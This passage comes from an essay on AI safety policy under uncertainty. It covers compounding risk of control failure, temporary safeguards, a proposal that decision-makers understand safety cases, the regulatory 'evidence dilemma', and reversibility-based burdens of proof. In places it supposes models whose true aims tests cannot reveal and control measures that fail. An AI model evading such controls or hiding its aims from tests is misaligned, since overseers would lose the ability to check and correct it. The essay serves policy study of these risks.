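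How safe this is depends on how long the checks take to arrive and how much more capable AI becomes in the meantime. Suppose the chance that control fails is 1% in the first year and doubles each year as models improve. The total risk is then about 7% over three years and about 51% over six. If developers stopped making their models more capable and the risk stayed at 1% a year, the six-year risk would be only about 6%.

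Developers may also have weak incentives to finish alignment research. A controlled system can be very profitable, and each year without a disaster makes expensive alignment research look less urgent. But a clean record is weak evidence that the next model will be safe, because its abilities may exceed the limits that held its predecessor. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey, raises the possibility that the resources needed for interpretability will grow faster than models' capabilities, which could put a full understanding of future systems out of reach. Developers would then have to rely permanently on safeguards designed to be temporary.

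Developers might also relax the limits too soon. The survey warns that incorrect or incomplete interpretations can give false confidence in a model's safety. To guard against both mistakes, a developer could state in advance what evidence would justify relaxing a limit, and agree to stop increasing capability if it didn't have that evidence by a set date. The second commitment is more demanding because it would take effect when the developer's research had fallen short and it had a valuable product to improve.

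### Understanding as a condition of deployment

The person who decides whether the evidence is good enough may not understand it. Barrett and colleagues argue that a good safety case was once evidence that its writers understood the system, because they could not have written it otherwise. It is weaker evidence now that companies work under time pressure and AI can write coherent documents that no person has thought through.

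A proposal published in August 2026 makes understanding something an auditor can assess. The person responsible for a decision has to understand the argument for safety, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself, and why that decision is the right one to be making. For each of these, they should be able to reason from the evidence, explain the conclusion in their own words, predict the effects of a change, challenge the argument, and say how they would revise it. One suggested test is to defend the safety case without AI help.

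The decision-maker also lists what they do not understand and marks which items the decision depends on. For instance, they might not know how a test works but need only its result. If the decision does depend on an item, they have to come to understand it, justify relying on someone who does, or treat the gap in their understanding as a reason not to decide.

Under this rule, permanent uncertainty would leave only refusal, as Yampolskiy recommends, because nobody could close the gap or understand it. But the decision-maker can sometimes change the decision so that it no longer depends on the gap. A team of four did this while trying the method for 12 weeks on a fictional company whose robots share a workspace with people. The company wanted to use Gemini 2.5 to write software. The team could not make an adequate case for general use, so it limited use to one department, added safeguards,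 and changed the decision to whether to invest in more safeguards and evidence.

The trial showed that the method could change a decision, but not that it leads to better ones. The team never tested the decision-maker's understanding and had no real evidence about the new safeguards. Barrett and colleagues also leave open how much a chief executive should understand when information passes from safety engineers to a head of research to a technical director before reaching them. They suggest that an inability to understand an AI system may itself be worth knowing. This seems right, because a company can plan around a gap in its understanding once it has recorded it, but might never notice the gap if it has a polished safety case.

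### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a similar problem in deciding when to regulate AI. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, called it the "evidence dilemma" in January 2025. If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to prevent harm.

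Some researchers responded that AI policy should be based on evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding a high standard of evidence before regulating can lead governments to neglect serious risks. They proposed that the first rules help people identify and study those risks. This removes much of the dispute, because people who want more evidence before governments act have reason to support rules that produce it. Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on reducing uncertainty also supports such rules.

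Rules of this kind resolve the dilemma only if the uncertainty is reducible. If no evidence can settle whether a system is safe, whichever side must prove its case will always lose, so assigning the burden of proof decides the policy. Hunt and Yampolskiy would require companies to prove that their products are safe, and *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* puts the burden on anyone who says people can control superintelligence. But the claim that safe AI is impossible also needs support. Yampolskiy's own paper quotes Yudkowsky's point that this is a claim about every possible design, so a single safe design would refute it.

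One reasonable compromise would make the burden of proof depend on whether people could undo the decision. A company could release a product after ordinary tests if it can withdraw the product later, but would need much stronger evidence before releasing a model's weights or giving a model control of critical infrastructure. Governments would still have to judge which decisions are reversible, but they can often do that without knowing the model's goals.

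### Measures that make sense under either answer

Some measures are useful whether the uncertainty is temporary or permanent. If companies have to report serious incidents, researchers get data for building a science of AI, and governments learn about failures that no one could have predicted. Protecting a model's weights from theft preserves the option of withdrawing the model, which is useful even if the uncertainty is temporary and essential if it is permanent.

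Permission to use a system could expire after a fixed period, as in the fictional company's three-month safety claim. If understanding improves, renewal gets easier and the periods can get longer. If it doesn't, the company has to keep showing that its safeguards can handle its current models. But governments would need to be willing to refuse a renewal, even after thousands of businesses had come to depend on the system.

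The first steps Drexler suggests also pass this test. Rivals would begin by working together on verification methods, safety standards and defensive uses of AI, while keeping their current strategic positions. Good verification would let them confirm compliance with a temporary slowdown while research continued, or with a permanent ban if the research failed. They can start developing it before they agree on which they want.

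More drastic policies depend on one answer being right. A permanent ban would give up large benefits if researchers could have learned to make superintelligence safe within 20 years. Removing safeguards because a model passed its tests would be reckless if those tests can never reveal its aims. Narayanan's advice to promote the spread of AI also depends on one answer, even though the slides pair it with resilience. Wider use would expose small failures and give people practice dealing with them, but it would also make a dangerous system harder to withdraw. Promoting wider use is a good policy for AI whose failures people can survive and correct.
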